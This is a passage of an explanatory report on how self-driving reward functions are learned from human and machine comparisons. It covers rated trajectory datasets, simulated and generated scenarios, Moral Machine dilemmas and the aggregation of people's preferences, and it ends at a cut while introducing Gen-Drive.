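
### What recordings still lack

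The researchers drew the crashes in KITScenes LongTail's reference trajectories by hand rather than taking them from recordings, and did the same for the trajectories that leave the road. None of Waymo's 11 categories is for collisions involving the car itself. Waymo's raters can mark down a trajectory that crosses someone's recorded path, but the log doesn't show whether that person would have jumped out of the way or how badly they would have been hurt.

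Waymo's labelling also excludes situations where harm is unavoidable. Raters must include at least one appropriate trajectory, and the best of the three never scored below 6, the minimum for driving that counts as safe and feasible. The other two can both be unsafe, so the scores contain some comparisons between bad options, but the fixed deductions barely distinguish a minor scrape from a fatal collision.

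More driving would help only up to a point. Suppose a kind of accident happens once in 100 million miles. A log the size of the one Xu and colleagues searched would have about a 6% chance of containing even one example, and collecting 1,000 examples would take about 100 billion miles. Even with a whole fleet's takeovers to learn from, Ren and colleagues plan to use generated scenarios for the rarest cases.

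## Can built scenarios supply the missing comparisons?

In a simulator, engineers can safely stage a once-in-100-million-miles accident as often as they like, varying the car's trajectory to give raters as many versions as they need to compare. But someone has to decide what the other road users do, how the scene looks and how often each kind of event comes up, and each of these decisions can distort the learned reward.

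### Motional's 92 scenarios

The self-driving company Motional built a public dataset of this kind, described in *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021). It contains 576 trajectories through 92 simulated scenarios, about six per scenario. Each of its 1,682 queries pairs two trajectories through the same scenario. Sixty-five raters gave 40,560 answers, an average of 24 per query.

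The researchers wanted scenarios that force a trade-off between driving rules, and experts had written 14 rules for the purpose. The researchers built some scenarios by hand and picked others from a large number that a traffic simulator had produced.

| Subject | Rules |
| --- | --- |
| Collisions | Don't hit pedestrians or other vulnerable road users; don't hit vehicles |
| Pedestrians | Keep clear of those beside the road; keep clear of those on it; slow down visibly for anyone in the car's path |
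| Position | Stay on the road surface; stay on the correct side; stay in lane |
| Other vehicles | Yield when they have right of way; keep clear of parked cars and of vehicles to the right, to the left and in front |
| Speed | Stay under the limit |

Each rule has a violation score, which is zero if the car obeys the rule and higher for more serious breaches. Trajectories broke four rules on average, most often those on lane keeping and clearance to vehicles, and about 4% broke none. About 14% of the queries included a collision.

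The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each had at least 3,000 approved tasks, an approval rating of at least 97%, and over 20,000 self-reported miles of driving in North America. After passing a required test of easy pairs, they watched two videos at a time and picked the one with the more reasonable driving.

The researchers measured agreement on each query as

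a = |n_A − n_B| / (n_A + n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of raters who chose each trajectory. An even split gives 0 and a unanimous answer gives 1. In 763 queries a was above 0.8, which means that more than 90% of raters agreed. In 180 it was at most 0.2, a split of 60 to 40 or closer. These counts don't tell us how often people agree about everyday driving, because the researchers deliberately mixed easy and hard queries.

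### What the answers revealed about the rules

In one query, raters chose between a collision with a vulnerable road user and a collision with a vehicle. Of the 34 raters, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle.

Other answers exposed faults in the experts' rules. In one query, one trajectory changed lanes to keep its distance from a pedestrian who was not on the road. All 14 raters preferred the trajectory that didn't change lanes, which suggests that the rule required too much room. In another query, 33 of 34 raters preferred a slow pass by a pedestrian on the road to a much faster one, although the slow pass had the worse clearance score, because the rule didn't account enough for speed. A third query, with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, showed that the list lacked a rule about giving way there.

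### Experts' ranking against fitted rewards

Helou and colleagues used the answers to test a rulebook, a ranking of the rules by importance that experts had written without seeing the data. To compare two trajectories, a program finds the most important rule each one breaks and picks the trajectory whose broken rule is less important. If that rule is the same for both, it picks the trajectory with the lower violation score.

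The rulebook leaves some rules unranked, such as clearance to the left and clearance to the right, so the researchers could not use it to answer 118 queries. For these, they used a small decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the violation scores) fitted to the raters' answers.

They also fitted several models to the answers alone. One was logistic regression on the difference between the two trajectories' violation scores, which is equivalent to a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry model. Another was a random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees. They tested every fitted model on scenarios that were not used to fit it. To determine the "correct" answer to each query, they computed a Bradley-Terry score for each trajectory from all the raters' answers.

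| Share of raters in the majority | Queries | Rulebook with decision tree | Linear reward | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 54.3% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 70.6% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| All queries | 1,682 | 78.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |

The rulebook was right on 78.9% of the queries it could answer by itself. The median rater matched the correct answer 84.1% of the time, though raters have a slight advantage because their own answers helped determine what was correct.

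The linear reward's overall lead over the rulebook is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, which is about 2.5 to 3 percentage points. Fitting weights to 40,560 answers therefore gave no clear overall improvement on the experts' ranking. The fitted reward may have done better where raters largely agreed, perhaps because a weighted sum can trade a small breach of one rule against a large breach of another. In one query, a car could either pass very close to a vehicle on its right or move slightly onto the wrong side of the road, and all 14 raters preferred moving over. The rulebook ranks driving on the correct side above clearance to the right, so it treats even a tiny move onto the wrong side as worse than a very close pass.

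The collision query shows the danger of such trade-offs. Both the linear reward and the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better than hitting the vehicle, while 29 of the 34 raters chose the opposite. The rulebook's ranking matched the majority's because its top rule is to avoid hitting vulnerable road users. A fitted reward can therefore be accurate on average and still be wrong about the event that matters most. One query can't show how common such errors are, but it is a strong reason to check collisions separately.

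Helou and colleagues note that they could have given collision queries more influence in the fitting, though collisions were already far more common in the queries than on the road. They also suggest combining expert ranking with learning from raters. Experts could, for example, fix the order of the collision rules and leave the weights for clearance and lane keeping to the raters. Ranking every rule by hand gets harder as the list grows, since 14 rules already involve 91 pairwise decisions.

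### What the raters couldn't see

The videos came from an old version of Motional's simulator. Helou and colleagues report that raters had difficulty judging speed and comfort from them, and that it was sometimes unclear whether a collision had happened. The dataset covers only sunny weather on two maps, one urban and one suburban. It has no traffic lights, stop signs, reversing cars or bicycles, so it contains no comparisons of ways to pass a cyclist.

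As in Waymo's ratings, the other road users followed fixed paths, so a vehicle might drive straight into a car that pulled in ahead of it. Raters who reject such a trajectory are judging the video correctly, but the reward learned from their answers will penalize pulling in too heavily.

### Letting a program invent the situations

People who build scenarios by hand include only the events they think of. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had a program invent the behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, starts with recordings of random actions. From these, a neural network called a world model learns to predict what each action leads to. The program then searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

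J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability according to the world model, J(τ) measures how useful a person's answer would be, and λ sets how much realism counts. The program uses four versions of J in turn, which favour:

- trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- trajectories with a high predicted reward, some of which may really be bad
- trajectories with a low predicted reward, to collect examples of danger
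- trajectories unlike any that the person has already judged

The second and third versions check predictions that the reward model may already make with confidence. Information gain would skip many of these.

The answers were labels (good, unsafe or neutral) for each moment of a trajectory, though the researchers say comparisons would also work. They used simulated users who knew the true reward. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap, starting far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that could ask only about trajectories from the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The researchers had designed this task so that imagining unfamiliar positions would help.

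In a car-racing game with similar training and test conditions, the strictest realism setting gave the best results. How much queries should differ from ordinary driving therefore depends on how much the car's future situations will differ from those in training, which engineers don't know for rare events.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional game world without falling off the edge. Contractors explored this world for 160 hours to provide data for the world model, and rated clips for only 10 hours, by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. The agent collected two apples on average. An agent trained with standard reinforcement learning collected all three, but fell at least 900 times during training. ReQueST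 training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes contractors made while exploring.

The division of labour is encouraging for driving, because car companies already have the recordings that a world model needs. However, Rahtz and colleagues left real-world use as an open question. They also warn that the method relies on learning from near-misses, and that some accidents happen without one.

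### Driving inside a learned simulator

ReQueST's search for useful trajectories is slow, taking over three minutes of computing per clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips behind one of its best results. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), a person instead creates the trajectories by driving inside the world model, where crashes are harmless. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each provided enough material, again in a racing game.

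The person then compared pairs of clips and said whether each clip was safe. If only one clip was safe, the label μ in the cross-entropy loss was 1 or 0. If both were safe, the preferred clip got only 0.75, so that safety counted for more than speed. After 500 queries, which took about 66 minutes to answer, the car went onto the grass significantly less often than one trained on plain comparisons. It also slowed down more for turns and covered less of the track.

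If both clips were unsafe, this version recorded a tie. It therefore discarded the kind of information found in Motional's collision query, where both options were bad but most people thought one was worse. A later version let the rater name the most serious danger, such as hitting another car.

World models also produce faulty images. Two people went through the same 600 queries, and both skipped 172 of them because the images were faulty or the right answer was unclear. Where both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the queries that involved danger and 23% of the rest. Two raters is a very small group, but their answers suggest that people may find it easier to agree on what is unsafe than on what is good.

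### Making other drivers dangerous

In adversarial generation, a program changes the behaviour of other road users to endanger the car. If the program optimises only for collisions, it can produce vehicles that spin on the spot or make impossible turns to hit their target. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a method meant to keep the danger plausible. SAGE starts with real traffic recorded by Waymo and gives one other vehicle a new path.

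SAGE learns from comparisons of these paths, but the comparisons come from a formula, not people. The formula always ranks a path that follows the road layout above one that doesn't. It ranks the paths that follow the layout by their danger score minus a penalty for unnatural motion. The researchers train one network to favour danger and another to favour realism. A user can then blend the two in any proportion without further training.

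The scenarios were tested on a car that replayed its recorded path and on one trained by reinforcement learning, which could respond. The table's penalties for unnatural behaviour come from the replay test.

| Source of the scenarios | Collisions, replayed path | Collisions, car that responds | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rule | 100% | 66% | 2.80 |
| CAT, an earlier method | 95% | 30% | 8.94 |
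| SAGE, most dangerous | 76% | 28% | 1.43 |
| SAGE, balanced | 50% | 14% | 0.48 |
| SAGE, most realistic | 16% | 11% | 0.33 |

The car avoids many of the collisions when it can respond. This helps with collecting comparisons, because raters can compare a response that avoids the crash with one that doesn't. If the crash were unavoidable, they could only choose between harms, as in a moral dilemma. But the penalty is only a formula's estimate of realism, and nobody asked drivers whether they had seen anyone behave like this.

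### Do generated videos look and behave like traffic?

Recent world models generate video that resembles the view from a car's cameras, which might make speed and collisions easier to judge than in Motional's simulator. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) had ten annotators rate such videos from 1 to 10 for realism, physical plausibility, consistency and the safety of the road users' behaviour. The annotators gave 26,808 scores, with averages of only about 2 to 3. The researchers also tested an existing driving model in several generated worlds, where it completed at most 13.5% of its route before it crashed, left the road or ran out of time. The model had scored a respectable 71% to 79% in open-loop tests in the same kind of world.

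Newer models address the problem of road users who don't react. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model to predict how surrounding vehicles will move in response to the car's planned path, and then to generate video that matches the prediction. People compared its videos with those of five other models and preferred the road users' reactions in ReactDrive's videos in 96.0% of 623 comparisons.

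That is good evidence that the reactions look more natural, but not that they are correct. The training data contains only other drivers' reactions to the path the car actually took.

An ordinary world model also rarely shows an accident, because accidents are rare in its training data. In *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026), a program steers the model towards one. The model makes each video from random noise, so different noise gives a different future for the same driving. The user types a description such as "a collision occurs", and a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, judges whether the video matches. The program adjusts the noise to raise

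log p(yes) − log p(no)

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the vision-language model gives to each answer. Pushed too far, the noise no longer resembles anything from training and the video becomes implausible, so the program also keeps the noise statistically normal. In tests on driving and robot arms, the share of serious outcomes that the method detected rose from 54% to 94%. "Plausible" here means plausible to the world model, which may itself be wrong about how often, and how, cyclists fall.

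Most of the human judgments in this work concern the video rather than the driving. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), for example, reports that 15 experts compared the output of five world models on 60 scenarios. These judgments help engineers choose a simulator, but they can't be used to fit a driving reward. *Gen-Drive*, however, bases its reward on comparisons of generated traffic scenes.

### Would the weights hold on a real road?

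Built scenarios contain far more danger than ordinary driving. If the reward formula can express everything that people care about, the extra queries about dangerous events make some weights more precise without biasing them. They can bias the weights when the formula leaves something out, as with the wobbling cyclist mentioned earlier.

Suppose that raters want a clearance weight of 1 behind a steady cyclist and 4 behind a wobbling one. The weight on progress is 1. In every query, trajectory A has 1.0 more clearance than B and 1.0 less progress. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters choose A 50% of the time for a steady cyclist and 95% of the time for a wobbling one. A program that can't tell these cases apart fits one weight to the overall share P of answers for A:

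clearance weight = 1 + ln[P / (1 − P)]

| Queries with a wobbling cyclist | Answers for A | Fitted clearance weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 55% | 1.18 |
| 50% | 73% | 1.98 |
| 90% | 91% | 3.28 |

With a realistic mix of steady and wobbling cyclists, the reward doesn't account for the wobble. With mostly wobbling cyclists, the car stays too far behind steady ones. No mix gives the right weight for both, so engineers can't solve the problem by matching the frequencies on the road. As with rain, they need a combined feature, here clearance multiplied by wobbling. With a weight of 3 on that feature, the reward is right in both cases, and the mix no longer matters as long as there are enough queries of each type.

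Poor realism is harder to correct because collecting more answers doesn't help. If cars look slower on video than they are, raters will accept speeds that would frighten them on the road. Mistakes about danger do the most damage. When Kazantzidis and colleagues deliberately corrupted the answers about unsafe clips, their method coped with errors in up to about 10% of them but broke down above 15%. It coped much better with errors in 60% of the answers about safe driving.

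There is little direct evidence on transfer. Helou and colleagues tested their fitted models on new scenarios, but these came from the same simulator and the same two maps. Kazantzidis and colleagues moved a reward from a learned simulator into the game that the simulator imitated, then altered the game. The car could still drive the track in the opposite direction, or with either the grass or the road in a different colour. When both colours changed, its performance dropped sharply, probably because the reward model had learned to recognise the road by its colour. A reward model trained on generated images of streets could have a similar weakness.

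Nie and colleagues tested whether training on one generator's scenarios prepares a car for another's. The table shows how often each car collided.

| Training scenarios | Tested on SAGE | Tested on CAT | Tested on hand-written rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |
| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Hand-written rule | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| Unaltered recordings | 44% | 45% | 46% |

Training on any of the dangerous scenarios helped with the others, so some of the skill transfers. But each car did best, or tied for best, on the type of scenario it had trained on. Some of these gaps are within the variation between runs. All the cars learned from a fixed reward, so the experiment is evidence about driving skill, not about weights fitted to people's answers.

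Wang and colleagues come closest to real driving. They added generated videos to a planner's real training data, and the planner scored 85.1 on a rule-based test, compared with 83.8 when the extra videos came from another world model. The gain is small, and it too is in the planner's performance rather than in a learned reward.

None of these teams checked whether weights fitted to built scenarios predict people's judgments of real driving. Baidu's reward ran on real roads, but it was learned from recordings. Researchers could check by rebuilding some recorded scenes in a simulator, having raters compare the same trajectories in both versions, and fitting a reward to each set of answers. If the weights on speed or clearance differed, engineers would know which ones not to take from the simulator.

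## What do moral dilemmas teach a driving reward?

A simulator can also stage a dilemma, a scenario in which every available trajectory hurts someone or breaks a rule. Waymo's raters never had to judge one. Some researchers have proposed dilemmas as training data because ordinary driving doesn't show how people rank harms. Comparisons between a crash and a safe trajectory show only that crashes deserve a negative weight. To learn how much worse people think it is to hit a pedestrian than a parked van, researchers have to ask them to choose between harms, as Motional did in one of its queries.

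### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma shows a self-driving car with failed brakes that will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 types that include a pregnant woman, a male executive, a criminal and a dog. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, in sessions of 13 dilemmas.

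Twelve of the 13 dilemmas test gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters, with two dilemmas for each. The other is entirely random. The program also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This lets the researchers estimate the effect of each factor separately.

Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the elderly, so they chose the young about three times in four. They also strongly preferred to spare humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Their preference for staying on course was much weaker, and Awad and colleagues consider it too weak to matter much in policy debates.

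### Fitting weights to the answers

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million of these answers, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could choose for a car. They intended it only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the harm has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

They describe each outcome by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 types, and how many in total. The probability that a person prefers outcome A is

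P(A) = Φ(w·(x_A − x_B))

where x is the list of features, w the person's weights and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that the person will choose A 84% of the time, compared with 73% under Bradley-Terry.

The program fits separate weights for each person and averages them. In an emergency, the car would have no time to evaluate 1.3 million models, so it would choose the outcome that scores highest under the average weights. The researchers proved that any voting rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support would accept this choice, provided the rankings are generated by the averaged model.

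The averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but this comparison doesn't test whether the individual models were right about the people. Each person gave only about 14 answers on average, and a program that can adjust 23 weights can usually fit any 14 answers perfectly. In a simpler simulation with ten features and 20 voters, the models led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 answers per voter and 92.4% when fitted to 100.

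Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work that offers a remedy. It assumes that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so each person's answers help estimate everyone else's weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead keeps only people who gave between 100 and 500 answers. This provides more data per person, but people who choose to judge at least 100 fatal accidents may not be typical.

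*Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Thapa, Griffith and Rathore) fits a Bradley-Terry model to people's choices between saving a small group and saving a larger one. The fitted model sets how much weight a simulated agent gives to each of two moral theories, one based on the number of deaths and one under which diverting a trolley into someone is wrong. Under one of the paper's two voting schemes, the agent in the classic trolley problem follows whichever theory has more than half the weight. Most people prefer to save the larger group, so the agent always diverted the trolley. The Bradley-Terry model measures the size of that majority, but the size did not affect the agent's choice under this scheme.

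All these models compare outcomes, not trajectories. Their features include who dies, but not how fast the car was going or how much room it left. A planner can't use the weights without a separate prediction of how likely each trajectory is to lead to each outcome.

### Whose weights should the car use?

The Moral Machine's visitors did not all agree. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere, and strongest in a cluster dominated by Latin America. But when Awad and colleagues split the visitors by gender, age, education, income, politics or religion, no preference changed direction. (The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries' populations.)

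Averaging gives each person equal influence over the weights, but not over the decisions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse a population of two groups, each with a single set of weights. They treat each set as an arrow of length 1. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more often the groups disagree. The average points somewhere between them, closer to the majority's arrow, and the minority's share of the disputed decisions is

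share = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority)

The table applies this to a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs on which they disagree | Disputed pairs the minority wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority therefore gets less than its proportionate share, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement. The groups can also exaggerate their views to pull the average their way. If both do, either their reports never stabilize or the majority wins every disputed case. The website's visitors had little reason to exaggerate, since no carmaker had promised to use their answers, but they would have a reason in an official consultation.

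One alternative is to draw a person at random for each decision and use that person's weights. This removes the incentive to exaggerate and gives the minority influence in proportion to its size, but two identical cars could treat identical accidents differently.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which policies a society could accept, instead of which one should win. Under one of their rules, a group can block a policy that none of its members approves of if

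(group's size) / (number of people who approve of the policy) > 1 − (share of policies that everyone in the group likes better)

Suppose 20 out of 100 people reject a policy and the other 80 approve of it. The left side is 0.25, so the 20 can block the policy if they all prefer more than 75% of the alternatives to it. If more people reject a policy than approve of it, those who reject it can always block it.

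The researchers tested several voting rules on Bradley-Terry models fitted to Moral Machine answers from 137 countries. Each country counted as one voter, and each test had 100 candidate policies. Even under simple majority approval, no policy was approved that a minority could have blocked under a proportional veto. In similar tests with data on who should receive a donated kidney, majority approval allowed such a policy in 37 of 60 cases. The countries seem to agree enough for majority rule to do little harm. But each country's model averages over its people, which hides minorities within the country, and the researchers derived each country's approvals from its model's weights instead of asking anyone which policies were acceptable.

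### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Ethical Decision Head* and use comparisons of dilemmas to train a policy, the part of a program that chooses actions. They wrote 200 scenarios in which the car can no longer brake in time. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The policy can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

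Written rules label the action that harms the fewest pedestrians as correct. That action is staying on course in 60 scenarios, swerving left in 100 and swerving right in 40. The researchers used 160 scenarios for training and 40 for testing.

Two raters from a college population, neither of whom had studied the relevant ethical theories, chose the more ethically appropriate response in each pair they saw. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy on a mixture of this learned reward, weighted 0.7, and a fixed safety reward, weighted 0.3. They trained a second policy without the human comparisons.

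The policy trained with human comparisons was 42.5% accurate against the casualty-minimising labels, while the other policy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the policy faithfully learned this. They relate the result to omission bias, people's tendency to judge harm caused by action more severely than harm caused by inaction.

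Omission bias is well established in psychology, and a reward learned from biased answers might keep a car heading towards five people when it could swerve towards one. However, this experiment is poor evidence that this happened.

An accuracy of 42.5% means 17 correct answers out of 40. If the test set has the same mix of labels as the full dataset, a program that always swerves left would get about 20 right. With so few scenarios, the policy's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 58%, which includes the 33% expected from random guessing.

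The errors don't fit the explanation well either. The policy never swerved left, the most common correct action, but it did swerve right. A dislike of acting should discourage swerving in either direction. Perhaps the raters saw swerving right as self-sacrifice, for example because it took the car off the road, but the paper gives no evidence of this. The policy may simply have trained badly, since it never used one of its three options.

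Inaction and self-sacrifice together could explain almost any mistake, since staying on course counts as inaction and swerving can count as self-sacrifice. Self-sacrifice should even have improved the score in many cases, because the labels are based only on pedestrians, so a swerve that kills the passengers and spares everyone on the road is labeled correct.

Mbrice and colleagues are inconsistent about the cause. In the discussion they deny that the model failed, but in a graph caption they say the reward model overfit to noise in the human answers. Overfitting is plausible. They don't report how many comparisons they collected or how often the reward model agreed with the raters. If one training iteration covers the stated 2,048 decisions, their settings imply that the reward model was updated only about 19 times, on 32 pairs each time.

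To rule out a technical fault, the researchers also trained a policy on a rule they call Kantian, under which the car must always stay on course. The policy learned it reliably. But a policy can follow this rule without telling scenarios apart, so this control can't show that the system can learn a rule that depends on the scenario.

The 90.3% is also hard to interpret. It can't be a score on the 40 test scenarios, because 36 correct answers give 90.0% and 37 give 92.5%. Nor can it be a score on 160 or 200 scenarios. It may be an average over many decisions during training, in which case it isn't comparable with the 42.5% on the test set.

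A better control would replace the two raters with a simulated rater that always prefers the response with fewer casualties. If the policy then reached about 90%, the human answers would be the likely cause of the drop. If it stayed near 42%, the training would be at fault. A simpler check, which requires no training, is to count how often the raters preferred the response that harmed more people.

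Mbrice and colleagues accept that their finding applies only to these two raters. If the two really preferred inaction to saving more lives, they were unusual, because visitors to the Moral Machine showed the opposite pattern.

The experiment is also further from driving than its name suggests. The researchers used the CARLA simulator only to illustrate a scenario, and each trajectory that the policy produces is a single choice among three actions. They also removed braking from the options, although a car that can't stop in time can still brake and hit someone more slowly.

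### What people want from their own car

Even when people answer a dilemma reliably, their answers depend on who they imagine themselves to be in it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 participants said it was more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

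Far fewer people wanted a car that would sacrifice its passengers to minimise casualties. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car. The median was 19 out of 100 for a car that minimised casualties and 50 for one that protected its passengers at all costs, even though participants still rated the sacrifice as moral.

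Regulation could solve this problem by making every car minimise casualties, but participants disliked the idea. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 under such a regulation and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the rule could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of cars that are safer overall. The participants were rating imaginary purchases in 2015 and had probably never ridden in a self-driving car, so the size of the gap may have changed.

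So the same query can give a driving reward different weights depending on its wording. People are likely to answer "What should the car do?" as citizens and "Which car would you ride in?" as passengers. A pedestrian might give a third answer. If a team doesn't specify which role people should answer in, it will collect a mixture without knowing the proportions.

### What a forced choice hides

The Moral Machine did not give participants the option to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose the women. When other participants could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

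People may have chosen that option only because it didn't mention killing, so in a second study the researchers reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Between 85% and 93% still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status, but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In 2017, a German ethics commission had already ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age.

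Engineers can easily make a reward function ignore gender, fitness and status by leaving them out of the features. The number of victims and the direction of the car would then have to determine the choice in each case. But no program can learn from forced choices that people want gender, fitness and status ignored. If a large majority chose to save women, the program would give gender a large weight.

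Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, identify a related problem with priorities that concern a whole pattern of decisions. For example, someone may want cars not to kill cyclists out of proportion to their numbers. Whether a car should then spare a cyclist in one accident depends on what cars do in all the others, which a single comparison doesn't show. They prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the priorities that depend most strongly on the pattern at all, even if the researcher suspects they exist.

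They also distinguish two reasons for being undecided. A person may not care about either option, or may care so much about both that no answer feels right, as in a choice between one's mother and 1,000 strangers. Forcing an answer hides both kinds of indecision, and the "about equal" button described earlier records them as the same response. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of queries needed, even when they didn't give the reason. This seems an easy improvement for dilemmas, where conflict is likely to be common.

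### Are dilemmas too unrealistic to be useful?

The most common complaint about dilemmas is that they assume too much certainty. In the Moral Machine, the passengers are certain to die if the car swerves, and the car can identify a doctor by sight. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic and say they needed them to keep the project manageable. Noothigattu and colleagues list the lack of probabilities and degrees of harm among the data's limitations. Thapa and colleagues add that the scenarios leave out vehicle speed, weather and road quality.

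Defenders reply that the rarity of such accidents doesn't matter, because engineers have to program some response to them. Their better argument concerns ordinary driving. Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine's creators, told Inside Science that a car's exact position on the road usually won't seem to raise an ethical question, but that over millions or billions of such moments, either more cyclists or more passengers will die depending on the position. He and his colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem.

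Some made-up numbers show how it connects dilemmas to trajectories. A car overtakes a cyclist and can pass close to the cyclist or further out, nearer the oncoming traffic. The harm that a planner should expect from a trajectory is

expected harm = P(cyclist dies) × h_cyclist + P(passenger dies) × h_passenger

where h says how bad each death is. The table adds this up over a billion overtakes.

| Trajectory | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Harm if all deaths count equally | Harm if a passenger counts three times |
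| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the cyclist | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Further out | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Passing further out is better if all deaths count equally and worse if a passenger's death counts three times as much as a cyclist's. The two trajectories tie if it counts twice as much. A dilemma between killing two cyclists and killing one passenger therefore involves the same trade-off that decides where this car should drive.

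This argument only partly justifies using dilemmas. The planner still needs the probabilities, which no rater can supply. The argument also assumes that people value a risk in proportion to its probability, and they may not. Thapa and colleagues suggest using data from studies of moral judgments under risk. The title of one such study, by Björn Meder and colleagues, reports "a preference for defaults". If people favour a default action when the outcome is uncertain, their answers about certain deaths will be a poor guide to how they want a car to distribute risk.

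Engineers also can't use the fitted weights directly as values of h. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people choose a young patient over an old one for a kidney 90% of the time, the young patient isn't therefore worth nine times as much to society. The percentage reflects how widely people agree as well as how much they care, and almost everyone might prefer a slightly smaller harm to a slightly larger one.

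A better way to estimate h is to vary the number of pedestrians saved and see when people's answers change, as Bonnefon and colleagues did in their second survey. On average, only 23% of participants approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian, but a clear majority approved once the sacrifice saved five or more. The typical participant, answering as a citizen, thus seems to have valued one passenger at between one and five pedestrians, a rough figure that a planner could use.

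Queries about graded risk would be closer to driving. Raters could compare the two overtaking trajectories, with the estimated danger to each person shown. The options could include injuries as well as deaths, and differ in impact speed as well as in who is hit. A reward fitted only to these dilemmas would not reward a car for braking before a crash it can't avoid.

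## How do current driving models train on comparisons?

To improve a driving model, researchers need judgments about trajectories, usually in large numbers, rather than the judgments about outcomes that dilemmas yield. They now get most trajectory judgments from rules or other AI models, even when a method has "preference" or "human feedback" in its name.

### Imitation first, then refinement

Driving models are usually trained in two stages, as Yang and colleagues describe in their survey. The model first learns to imitate recorded driving. Researchers then refine it with a signal about which of its trajectories are good. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained model, because a model trained on the new signal alone can lose ordinary driving skills.

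Refinement works only on trajectories that the model already produces at least occasionally. If a model never plans to wait behind a cyclist, a reward for waiting has no effect. The model also can't learn from its plans if they are all equally good. Researchers therefore put a lot of effort into making a model's plans vary before anyone or anything judges them.

### A reward model fitted to GPT-4o's answers

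*Gen-Drive* follows the procedure from the earlier sections most closely, but replaces the human rater with a machine. Its driving model generates the car's plan for the next five seconds together with the movements of nearby road users, so the other cars in each generated future can respond to the plan.

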